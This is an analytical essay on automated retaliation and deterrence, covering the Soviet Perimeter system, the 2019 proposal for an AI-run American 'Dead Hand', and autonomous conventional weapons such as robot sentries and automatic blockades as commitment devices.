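Soviet designers did consider a system that could launch without the officers. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes an early plan in which the supreme commander would start the system at the first signs of an attack. The command rockets would then launch automatically unless he sent an order to stop within a set period. This would let him cancel the launch after a false alarm, but the rockets would still launch if he had been killed. The planners gave up the automatic launch because they feared that the order to stop might not work, although a government trying to commit itself to retaliation might have wanted a launch it could not reliably stop.

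Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that he and his staff had designed a different version, in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. His account appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995). The director of Surikov's institute and the party official responsible for military industry approved the design. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently while he was chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

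Nine months earlier, Korobushin had given Hines and colleagues a very different account. He said the Soviet Union had a system that would automatically launch all its remaining missiles even if an attack had destroyed every leader and command centre. A combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it, without anyone pushing a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was off and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

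If both men were right, Korobushin had advised against the device he later described as working. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed. Of the four men it cites on the subject, only Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev, a party adviser on defence industry, could be among them. Surikov denied that the trigger was deployed, as did General Andrian Danilevich, who said the Soviets had found such systems "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. The interviewers wrote up the conversations with Surikov and Korobushin from notes, so an omitted remark about officers in a bunker might explain part of the contradiction.

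A 1985 memorandum supports Surikov and Danilevich. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. He would have had no reason to complain if Perimeter, which entered service that year, had been fully automatic. The memorandum and Surikov's account also suggest that the missile industry and its party overseers wanted an automatic system and that the military command did not.

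Even Podvig's statements vary slightly. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) quotes him as writing in 2006 that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In 2026 he wrote that the command system could in principle run without further human input once the leadership had issued the preliminary command, and that this capability had existed in the 1980s. The evidence most likely means that Soviet engineers could have connected the sensors directly to the launch circuit, but that commanders kept an officer between them.

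### Was it a commitment device?

Perimeter was a poor commitment device, first of all because Moscow never announced it. Its existence became public only after the Cold War, so it could not have influenced an American president during a Cold War crisis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from Dr. Strangelove's complaint that a doomsday machine is pointless if kept secret. The automatic proposal in Belyakov's memorandum would have met that complaint, because the leadership would have switched the system to automatic mode when war seemed imminent and officially notified the adversary. At least one Soviet official had therefore considered a real commitment device, but his superiors did not adopt it.

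Perimeter also left the decision to retaliate to people. It mainly addressed whether the Soviet Union would be able to retaliate after an attack. The remaining officers' willingness to do so was less of a problem than in the basic game, because the country would have less left to lose. If an attack has already cost the defender 95 of the 100 points it can lose, retaliation costs it at most another 5, instead of the 90 in the basic game. An officer in a bunker might still see no purpose in killing millions of Americans, but an attacker could hardly count on the officer refusing to retaliate.

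The system's conditions limited it to this extreme case, so it could not support a threat to retaliate over Berlin or a conventional invasion. If the leaders survived and stayed in contact, they still decided whether to retaliate.

Keeping Perimeter secret is strange even if it was meant to preserve the ability to retaliate. One possible reason is that secrecy protected the system's few rockets and bunkers from attack. Another, which Yarynich gave Thompson, is that the system was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. He would then be under less pressure to launch before the missiles landed.

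Soviet leaders may not have felt so secure. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that those who really understood the Soviet forces did not believe they could absorb an attack and respond effectively, and so preferred to strike first. Korobushin said the aim had been to launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected an attack. By his figures, radar would confirm incoming missiles about 14 minutes before the first impact, and Moscow could send its decision to every launch site in 13 seconds. Podvig, by contrast, thinks the main Soviet plan from the early 1970s was to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Perimeter fitted that plan if Podvig is right, but if Korobushin and Surikov are right, it was a last resort that gave leaders little reason to delay a launch.

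The restriction to crises was also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Kataev recalled that his department had treated the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. Perimeter was not yet in service, but officials who saw the period that way might have switched it on and left it on for months.

Reiter (2025), in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, concludes that no state, including the Soviet Union with Perimeter, has tied its hands by giving a computer the ability to carry out a commitment to war without human decisions. The evidence supports him on how the Soviet Union operated the system. It is less clear on whether the system could have acted alone, because Podvig states that an automatic mode was possible in the 1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter "semi-autonomous" and cite it as an example of a state delegating launch authority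 to lower-level commanders. RAND describes Dead Hand as automated, but only in the sense that it allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which is compatible with a human decision in the bunker. But the historian Steven Zaloga held that the system became operational with an automatic trigger, as did Blair in a 2003 article, according to Burr and Savranskaya.

Podvig himself raises the best objection to relying on the officers. He asks whether it matters if an operator turns the key on seeing a red light or the signal turns it directly. An officer trained to follow the procedure exactly might be almost no safeguard. Soviet officers did not always behave this way, since only one command centre obeyed a mistaken alert order in the 1970s. But those officers could see that there was no war. A crew under a mountain would have much less reason to hesitate if its instruments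 showed explosions and Moscow did not answer.

### The American counterparts

The United States tried to solve the same problem with two separate measures, delegated authority and rockets. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower gave several senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, and the government did not declassify the evidence for it until the 1990s.

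The United States had its Emergency Rocket Communications System more than twenty years before the Soviet Union had Perimeter. If normal links failed, its rockets would broadcast a recorded launch order to American nuclear forces, whose crews would still have to carry it out. The system began operating in 1963 with small rockets in Nebraska. From 1967 the Air Force used a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, and it retired them in 1991.

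| Arrangement | Who decides to retaliate if the leaders are dead? | Did its owner use it as an open threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Duty officers in a bunker, if authorised in advance | No |
| The proposal in Belyakov's memorandum | Nobody, once the leaders have switched it on | It would have notified the adversary |
| Eisenhower's predelegation | Senior American commanders | No |
| American emergency rockets | Whoever holds launch authority; the rockets only pass on the order | No |

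Eisenhower's delegation could have deterred a strike on Washington if Moscow had known of it, but he kept it secret. Soviet planners may still have guessed that some such arrangement existed. The rockets were less secret. Korobushin seems to have been giving a garbled account of them when he told Hines and colleagues about American "L-492" flying command centres that used the president's recorded voice to activate launch commands; the rocket programme's Air Force designation was 494L. Korobushin listed these command centres among the reasons the Soviet military had feared an American first strike, so at least one Soviet general saw a system designed to make retaliation possible as preparation for starting a war. He added that the Soviet Union had developed a similar but better system in 1977.

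### What is known of Perimeter today

Russian officials have acknowledged Perimeter but have explained little about it. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that the system existed and was on combat duty. In 2020, President Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was, according to The Moscow Times (2020).

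The most threatening reference came on 31 July 2025 from Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. Medvedev told Trump to remember his favourite films about the walking dead and how dangerous the supposedly non-existent Dead Hand could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", without saying whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. Medvedev had not said what action would trigger retaliation, so Trump had no demand to comply with or defy. The exchange is therefore poor evidence about whether such threats work, but the reference did not make Trump more cautious in public.

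In September 2026 three news organisations published an investigation of Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) traces purchases for the site between 2018 and 2024, including more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. The Insider reports that a Russian colonel, Y. Andreyev, wrote in 2025 that the facility went on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation.

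The purchases are good evidence of a large upgrade, but Danwatch's word "reactivated" is probably wrong. Podvig points to a military unit's chronology of the site, which dates the start of construction to 1982 and gives no sign that the facility ever shut down. *Expert Kazakov* (Belkin, 2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster, quotes a commentator who also says that Perimeter has always worked. The commentator is a political philosopher, not an engineer or officer, so his word adds little to Podvig's evidence.

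Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade, wrote that the system can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky explains that in the automated mode, a person still makes the final decision. In the automatic mode, the leadership would have to switch the system on, but no further human decision would be necessary. Khalin's statement is the strongest available evidence that Russia now has an automatic mode, but it is not evidence that anyone has turned it on. Podvig does not consider the capability new.

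Khalin made the claim in *Veteran Missileman*, a military newspaper, which is an unlikely place to warn an adversary. The day after Danwatch published its findings, *Russia has modernised the Perimeter retaliatory nuclear strike system* (Yesina, 2026) repeated them in the Russian government's newspaper and called Perimeter an automatic system. That brought the claim to a much wider audience, but still without an official statement of what would trigger the system. Russia has also made no public pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, so an adversary has some reason to doubt that humans would stay in control.

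Podvig worries more about automation at earlier stages, when Russia or the United States assesses a warning of attack and when Russian commanders decide whether to issue the preliminary command. Computers already do much of this work, and an error could start the rest of the procedure before any nuclear weapon had exploded.

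## Should the United States automate nuclear retaliation, as proposed in 2019?

In August 2019 Adam Lowther of the Louisiana Tech Research Institute and Curtis McGiffin of the Air Force Institute of Technology suggested that the United States might need something like Perimeter. Both had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons could soon leave a president too little time to order retaliation, and that artificial intelligence could instead carry out a response the president had chosen beforehand. The article appeared on War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs. Most replies were hostile, including one from the technology site Motherboard, which called it "a terrible idea".

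### The proposal

Lowther and McGiffin divide a nuclear response into three steps: detecting the attack, deciding what to do and directing the forces. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut the time to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles cut it to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might leave six minutes, according to a RAND engineer they cite. By their account, these missiles were still in development, but Russia already had stealthy cruise missiles that fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar.

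Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and the system would detect an attack, pick the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces. They say this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the machine would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that such a system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. It would therefore lack the safeguard that would have kept a slower machine from firing on the false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

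Lowther and McGiffin present automation as the last of four options. The United States could prepare to absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards, for example by moving its land-based missiles from silos onto roads and railways. Mobile missiles would mean redrawing a modernisation plan already due to cost $494 billion over ten years. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, but this is "antithetical to American values". Or it could station missiles close to its enemies, so that they had equally little time to react and might agree to negotiate, though negotiations fail if one power, such as China, stays away.

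They insist that their main concern is the shrinking time to respond to an attack, and that they are not committed to any one remedy. Field thinks they clearly favour automation, and their title supports his reading. But they waver between two versions of it. In one passage AI only helps people to detect an attack and match it to a plan, which they admit would relieve the time pressure "to a small degree", since the president would still have six minutes at most. Only the other version, in which a machine acts on a decision already made, removes that limit.

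They worry that a president could not respond in time, and never suggest that he would be unwilling to. This affects credibility because an enemy that expects to strike faster than the United States can respond may no longer fear retaliation. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz also classify the proposal, like Perimeter, as a defensive system.

The machine would also bind a reluctant president only if he could not cancel its response, and Lowther and McGiffin do not discuss whether he could. This might not matter much after an attack on the scale they fear, because he would have little left to lose by retaliating, but it would matter after a single explosion at a remote base.

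### Submarines need an order

Horowitz told Field that he did not expect the United States to build such a system, because its government is confident that enough weapons would survive any attack. A country in that position can tolerate faster missiles because it can always retaliate later. American missile submarines at sea are the main reason for this confidence.

Lowther and McGiffin object that retaliating later means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. This is a poor argument for automation, because a machine that launched within seconds would not stop the warheads already on their way, and the same people would die. A fast launch would save the American missiles still in their silos, but it would save lives only if it destroyed enemy missiles that had not yet taken off, or if the prospect of it prevented the attack.

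Lowther gave a better answer that October in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019). He distinguishes the "thick line", the full peacetime communications network, from the "thin line", the part meant to survive an attack. He fears that both could fail before the president has assessed the attack, considered the options and given an order. A submarine that survives but cannot receive orders has little deterrent value unless its captain has authority to act alone.

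Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, thought there were simpler ways to get an order through. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) recommends mobile command posts, duplicate communications, and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's next aircraft so that it could stay aloft for longer. He also suggests giving submarines a letter of last resort, a British practice in which the prime minister leaves sealed instructions for the captain to open if the government has been destroyed.

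The letter is a surprisingly good fit for the problem Lowther raised. Like his machine, it carries a decision made in advance, but it needs no working link to the capital, and the captain can take days to establish what has happened. The drawback is looser control, as with any predelegation.

An automatic system, meanwhile, would depend on much of the equipment whose weakness is supposed to justify it.

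| What might fail | Remedy without automatic launch | What automatic launch adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors miss the attack | Better sensors, and AI to combine their data | Nothing |
| The president dies or runs out of time | Successors in mobile or airborne command posts, or a letter of last resort | A response without waiting for anyone |
| Orders cannot reach the forces | Tougher links, or emergency rockets that broadcast the order | Nothing, unless its own links survive |
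| Silo missiles are destroyed | Submarines at sea, or mobile missiles | A chance to launch the missiles before impact |

Automatic launch shortens only one of the three steps, the decision. Much of Lowther and McGiffin's article is about weapons that are hard to detect, and a computer cannot respond to an attack that sensors have missed.

### How new is the danger?

O'Brien also argues that Russia's new weapons change little. The Avangard is a glide vehicle, which a ballistic missile carries aloft and releases to manoeuvre towards its target. On a long route it is slower than an ordinary ballistic warhead, so the president would have more time to respond but less idea of where it will land. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities but cannot reach the command headquarters in Nebraska. The Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, is about as hard to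 detect as other cruise missiles. He thinks Russia wants these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as Putin has said.

He concedes that cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could hit Washington with little warning, but replies that this was also true in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union might have used dozens of submarines. His reply shows that the danger is old, but not that it is tolerable. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an article by the journalist Ross Andersen, opposes the proposal but accepts its premise that the time for a decision is shrinking. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) repeats this concern.

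A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers roughly 530 kilometres in six minutes, so an enemy would have to fire it from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near the American coast. Washington is within that range, but the missile fields in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming are too far inland, and submarines on patrol keep moving. The shortest warning times therefore threaten the president more than the arsenal, which strengthens the case for giving other people the means to issue a launch order.

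### Could the machine judge an attack?

O'Brien wants AI to help decision-makers, including through intelligence work, but to leave the decision with them. In 1962, American analysts had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographs of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Nobody connected the two sets of photographs until January 1963, after the United States had spent the crisis planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that spotted such connections at once would make a crisis safer.

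O'Brien's doubts about going further concern the data. Lowther and McGiffin mention the program that became the world's best Go player, and O'Brien replies that a Go program always knows where the pieces are, which a nuclear command system would not. Before a crisis, an enemy has good reason to feed the system's sensors misleading data, and once fighting starts, the satellites and communications networks that supply the data are likely to come under attack.

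If an automated system treats a loss of data as a sign of nuclear attack, it may fire during a conventional war in which the enemy has only knocked out some satellites. But if it ignores the loss, an enemy can cut off its data and then strike. People would face the same ambiguity, but they could wait or telephone someone.

Choosing among responses makes the task even harder. A machine that waits for explosions only has to recognise them, but this one would have to judge who was attacking, with what weapons and on what scale. An enemy planning a real strike would want it to look small, to draw a small response. The enemy would have no reason to fake a large strike and bring retaliation on itself, but a third party might have a reason to fake one.

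Lowther replies that critics demand perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and follow the group. He argues that the United States has avoided nuclear accidents by using layers of safeguards, and that an AI would need layers too. He also refused to assume that the limits of 2019 would still hold "one, five, or ten years hence". He was right about that, and general doubts about AI's competence carry less weight now than they did then. But there is still no real nuclear attack to train an AI on. Horowitz stressed this gap to Field, and Lowther and McGiffin partly acknowledge it when they write that nuclear conflict allows no learning by repetition.

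Adding layers of checks does not solve the shortage of time. Sensors can check one another in seconds, but they may share a fault, and human review takes minutes that Lowther says the country will not have. People in a hurry may also check poorly. Field describes an experiment with pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted it without any, and afterwards they told the experimenters that there had been some. A president with six minutes to decide might do the same with a high-confidence warning from a machine. This is a reason to give people more time, and it is almost as strong an objection to using AI advice in a hurry as it is to automatic launch.

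### The official answer, and a narrower version

The Pentagon's most direct response came in September 2019 from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reports that he had read the article and immediately answered its title with "No. We do not." Shanahan called himself as strong a supporter of military AI as anyone could find, but he made nuclear command his one exception, partly because the technology was immature. His centre had no part in modernising the nuclear command system, so he was not announcing a decision about it. Although the technology has since matured, his *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) still holds that only human leaders should make launch decisions, which is also the declared American policy.

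The more modest half of the proposal has fared better. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that American early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* warns that under the Pentagon's plans, people may keep the final decision while machines do most of the judging of the enemy's intentions and the narrowing of the president's options.

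Lowther still supports automating the response. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), by the journalist Michael Hirsh, quotes him as saying that no president since Reagan has taken part in nuclear war games, and that the five minutes or so a president would have to decide is about the worst time to start learning. He wants presidents to work through scenarios in advance and program their choices into the system, which would respond automatically if it lost contact with the president. He thinks this would be "a pretty effective deterrent" against Russia and China, and doubts that it is more dangerous than relying on people.

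This proposal is better than the 2019 one. A president who is still in contact makes the decision himself, and he can wait if a warning is doubtful, as Yarynich said Soviet leaders could with Perimeter. Lowther compares the two systems, although Perimeter seems to have left the final decision to officers. His advice about rehearsal is sound whether or not a machine is used.

Christian Brose, head of strategy at the defence company Anduril, told Hirsh that he wants AI "nowhere near" nuclear command, and that the process should stay slow, manual and human. Anduril sells military AI, so his objection is unlikely to come from a general dislike of the technology.

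### When would it be an improvement?

Automatic launch would improve on the current US system only if an attack killed or silenced everyone with authority to retaliate but left the machine's sensors, computers and links working. This could happen, since a computer can react faster than a president's successor can be found. But a country able to build links that survive such an attack could connect them to an airborne command post instead.

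The enemy would also have to think retaliation was unlikely without the machine. Suppose that retaliation would lower the attacker's payoff by 100, as in the basic game, and that a completely successful strike would raise it by some amount.

| Chance of retaliation, as the attacker sees it | What success must be worth before attacking pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than about 5 |
| 50% | More than 100 |
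| 90% | More than 900 |
| 99% | More than 9,900 |

If submarines and existing command posts already make the chance of retaliation 90 per cent, a machine that raises it to 99 per cent would deter only those additional enemies that valued success between nine and 99 times as much as avoiding their own devastation, and such enemies are hard to imagine. If the chance is 5 per cent, the machine could deter an attack that would otherwise happen. Lowther's warnings about the thin line amount to a claim that the true figure may be falling towards the low end of the table, but he gives no estimate.

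This calculation does not fit a government convinced that the United States is about to strike. Such a government may attack simply to destroy as many American missiles as it can on the ground. Automatic launch would deny it that gain, but would also give it another reason to fear an American strike, because the system could launch by mistake.

The last condition is that the machine would have to prevent more nuclear attacks on the United States than it started nuclear wars by mistake, since the two would do harm on much the same scale. If the yearly chance of a surprise strike were 1 in 1,000 and the machine halved it, its chance of starting a war by mistake would have to stay below 1 in 2,000 a year. Engineers would need about 6,000 years of faultless operation to be 95 per cent confident of that.

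These conditions would differ in other countries. Lin (2025), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that any judgement of AI in nuclear command must take into account a country's forces, doctrine and communications. A state with a handful of missiles in silos, a few minutes' flight from its enemy, needs speed much more than the United States does. It would probably also have fewer sensors to help it recognise a false alarm.

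## Can autonomous conventional weapons commit a state to fight?

A conventional war over an ally would usually do a country less harm than a nuclear exchange, so a promise to fight one is easier to believe. Allies and enemies can still doubt it, because leaders may decide that a distant country isn't worth the losses. The traditional remedy is a tripwire force. Schelling's example was the Western garrison in West Berlin, about 12,000 troops, 7,000 of them American, who could not have stopped the Red Army. His answer to what so few soldiers could do, quoted in Reiter and Poast's *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), was "Bluntly, they can die." He thought Washington could not let the matter rest after they died. The same reasoning appears in the debate over a European force for Ukraine, where RUSI's *Ukraine. Beware the semantic minefield* objects that a force too far from the front for its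 soldiers to die is no longer a tripwire.

In the basic game, a garrison adds a penalty to conceding. If each side would lose 30 in a conventional war, a penalty above 20 is enough to make fighting better than conceding, compared with 90 for a nuclear war. But the threat of a conventional war deters less. An attacker with 10 to gain and 30 to lose holds back only if it thinks the chance of intervention is above 25 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent if it would lose 100.

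### Do dead soldiers bring their country into a war?

Reiter and Poast argue that deaths do not guarantee intervention. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew, and the public did not object. Attacks on two American destroyers in the autumn of 1941 killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. But none of these forces was guarding an ally's border, so they are only loosely comparable to the Berlin garrison.

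An attacker may also hope for a fait accompli, a conquest so quick that the defender must accept it or fight a harder war to reverse it. In a 2016 war game that Reiter and Poast cite, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn, the Latvian and Estonian capitals, in about 60 hours. After such a rapid advance, NATO's leaders might decide against a counter-attack even if they were furious about the deaths of their soldiers.

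Berlin is weaker evidence than Schelling supposed. Archives opened since he wrote indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin, so Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison had no attack to deter. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because Soviet leaders who assumed an invasion would mean war might never have planned one.

Their best case is Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, on condition that it was over before the Americans could respond.

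The small force failed to deter, although the United States did then go to war. But the case does not show why the larger force had worked, because 20,000 soldiers could fight better than 500 and also put more lives at risk. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) finds that deterrence works better when more American military power is on an ally's territory, and fails more often when more of it is merely nearby. This leaves a similar ambiguity, since forces on an ally's territory both strengthen the defence and put lives at risk.

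Surveys can isolate the effect of the deaths. Musgrave and Ward (2021), in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, found that hypothetical attacks on American troops overseas raised public support for escalation only modestly, and more from a desire for revenge than from concern about reputation. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, is more favourable to tripwires and argues that nationalism constrains a government once its soldiers are in place. The two works differ on how strong the effect is, but both attribute it to feelings about fellow citizens.

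### Robots in place of soldiers

People seem to feel much less strongly about losing machines than about losing people. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) put 28 people with military experience into seven teams and told each team that a hostile state had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three teams that lost a crewed plane and the four people aboard did. If the crew had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that lost a crew.

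Governments have behaved similarly. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, and Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been in it. An expensive robot is therefore a poor substitute for a soldier if the aim is to make its owner fight.

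These drones were on reconnaissance flights, though. A robot sentry would probably be destroyed as part of an invasion, which would give its owner other reasons to respond. And if a token garrison never deterred much, replacing it with robots loses little deterrence. *Rethinking Reassurance*, by Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg, even suggests that allies might trust drones and ship-based air defences more than a few troops, because a president would have less reason to withdraw the drones and defences in a crisis. It still treats a permanent American base as the best signal.

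RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) also reported mixed results. Its war game suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that switching to uncrewed systems may not look like a weaker commitment.

### A robot border in Korea

Leys considers what could happen if the United States replaced its soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas with autonomous sentries. In this scenario, a congressional report recommends the change to save money and reduce the danger to troops, and both liberal doves and conservative hawks support it. South Korea welcomes the sentries but wants the soldiers to stay. Even if the machines fight as well as the soldiers, ignoring their destruction would do an American president less political harm than ignoring the soldiers' deaths. South Korea might then trust the American promise less and build up its own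 forces, possibly with nuclear weapons.

Leys offers two solutions. The United States could keep its soldiers there and use the machines to support them. Or it could program the machines to cut their link to American commanders and strike once enough North Korean troops crossed the border.

The programmed strike would partly solve the problem of the fait accompli, because it would begin before North Korea could consolidate its gains or Washington could reconsider. But it would commit only the weapons already in Korea. Once they had fired, the president would still have to decide whether to send an army, and there would be no American deaths to add to the pressure to send one. If the conquest was worth 10 to North Korea and the strike did 5 in damage, North Korea would still gain by invading. To deter the invasion, the strike would have to do more damage, stop the advance or make a larger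 war with the United States likely. North Korea might bring about that larger war by retaliating against Americans elsewhere, but it could also choose not to retaliate.

### When fighting becomes cheap

Autonomous weapons can also make a threat believable without limiting a leader's options, by lowering the cost of war enough that the leader would be willing to fight. According to Sterbenz and Trager, a state will fight if *pv* − *c* is greater than zero, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value of the prize and *c* is the cost of the war.

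Suppose a strong state has a 90 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10 from a weak one, so its expected gain from war is 9. If it would also suffer losses worth 12, its net result is −3, and its threat to fight is a bluff. If autonomous weapons reduce those losses to 2, the net result is +7, and the weak state should believe the threat even if the strong one does little more than move its machines to the border.

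The calculation is different between equals. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and can bombard the other's cities, so that losses from war would be 100. If autonomous weapons reduced those losses by 10, fighting for a prize worth 10 would still have an expected result of 5 − 90, or −85. Only a state that valued the prize at more than 180 would fight, and its opponent could not directly observe how much it valued the prize. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect equals to keep using costly signals, including tripwire forces. They also expect a willingness to risk lives to become a stronger signal as machines make risking them less necessary.

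North Korea is poorer than the United States, but it can do enormous damage with its missiles and nuclear weapons. On this reasoning, robot sentries alone would not make an American threat to fight there believable. This supports Leys's concern about withdrawing the soldiers.

Lowering the costs of war also has disadvantages for the strong state. Moving machines to a border costs so little that it reveals little about the state's resolve. Sterbenz and Trager think that powerful states will rely more on their reputations, and may sometimes fight to protect them. They also expect such states to make threats over smaller issues, since more disputes might be worth fighting over when war costs less.

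The RAND doctoral dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) models a confrontation between major powers over a third country and finds that autonomous weapons may make war more likely. They can improve an aggressor's chance of success as well as reduce its costs. The dissertation advises the United States to improve its own chance of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, so that its promises are more credible. Cheaper mobilisation is a weaker signal, but it makes a promise easier to keep. A leader can still break the promise if the war begins to look more expensive.

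### An automatic naval blockade

In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023), an officer in the US Marine Corps Reserve, imagines a defending country that blockades an area with autonomous weapons. Without a further decision by the defender, the weapons will attack any foreign vessel or aircraft that comes within a set distance. An aggressor approaches with crewed forces, and the defender tries to convince it that the blockade is in automatic mode.

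The outcome depends on whether the weapons reliably do what their programmers intended, called predictable lethality, and whether the defender has signalled this effectively.

| | The defender has signalled effectively | The defender has not signalled effectively |
|---|---|---|
| **The weapons are predictable** | Tripwire Deterrence: both sides know what will happen at the line | Single-Side Uncertainty: only the defender knows |
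| **The weapons are unpredictable** | Tripwire Bluff: the aggressor wrongly believes that they are reliable | Brinkmanship Deterrence: neither side knows |

Sacks considers Tripwire Deterrence the most stable outcome because neither side is guessing about the weapons. He therefore recommends testing them openly, even though this would reveal some of their abilities to rivals.

His ranking is convincing, though limited. In Single-Side Uncertainty, the aggressor may sail into weapons it does not believe in, much as the secret machine in *Dr. Strangelove* deterred nobody. A Tripwire Bluff lasts only until the aggressor learns that the weapons are unreliable. Unpredictable weapons might also hit a ship that had stayed outside the line, which would give it less reason to stay out.

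But even the best of the four outcomes may not be stable. If breaking the blockade is worth 10 to the aggressor and it expects to lose ships worth 4, it will attack, and predictable weapons make the attack easier to plan. It can also look for a way to advance without triggering them. Sacks's first variable measures only whether the weapons follow their program, which may not suit the situation. For example, a reliable weapon would sink a foreign ship that had drifted across the line with a broken engine.

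His term "tripwire" also hides an important difference from Berlin, where the deaths of the defender's own soldiers would have given it a reason to fight. In the blockade, the defender has only machines at risk, while the aggressor has crews. Deaths would therefore give the aggressor a reason to hit back, as they did for the teams that lost a crewed plane in Lin-Greenberg's war game. The defender's program makes the first shots automatic, but the aggressor may decide whether a wider war follows.

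RAND's war game gives some further reason for caution. Players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, as the defender does in the blockade, but the systems' speed also led to inadvertent escalation. This was a single game, so it shows that such escalation can happen but not how often.

### Stopping an attack or punishing it

Many automatic weapons already in service do not depend on a threat to do something ruinous. The Phalanx, for example, is a gun that protects US Navy ships from incoming missiles at the last moment. Leys explains that its crew can set it to fire automatically because waiting for a person to approve each shot could mean losing the ship. No captain would be tempted to let the missile through, so the automation makes up for slow human reactions rather than a lack of will.

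Interception is a form of denial. Suppose an attacker loses 2 units by attacking, whatever the outcome, and gains 10 if the attack succeeds. If a defence stops more than 80 per cent of such attacks, the attacker loses on average, even if the defender never retaliates. The attacker has to believe that the defence works, but need not consider whether the defender will regret using it.

Reiter and Poast recommend replacing tripwires with denial, which means stationing forward troops that can defeat an invasion or at least slow it until help arrives. They accept that a fairly small force might do this with good enough equipment. Autonomous weapons could be part of that equipment. Leys's Korean sentries would also be more credible if they were programmed to attack the advancing columns instead of targets elsewhere in North Korea. A president might still want to stay out of the war, but would have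 less reason to call off weapons that were saving Seoul than weapons that were only retaliating for its capture.

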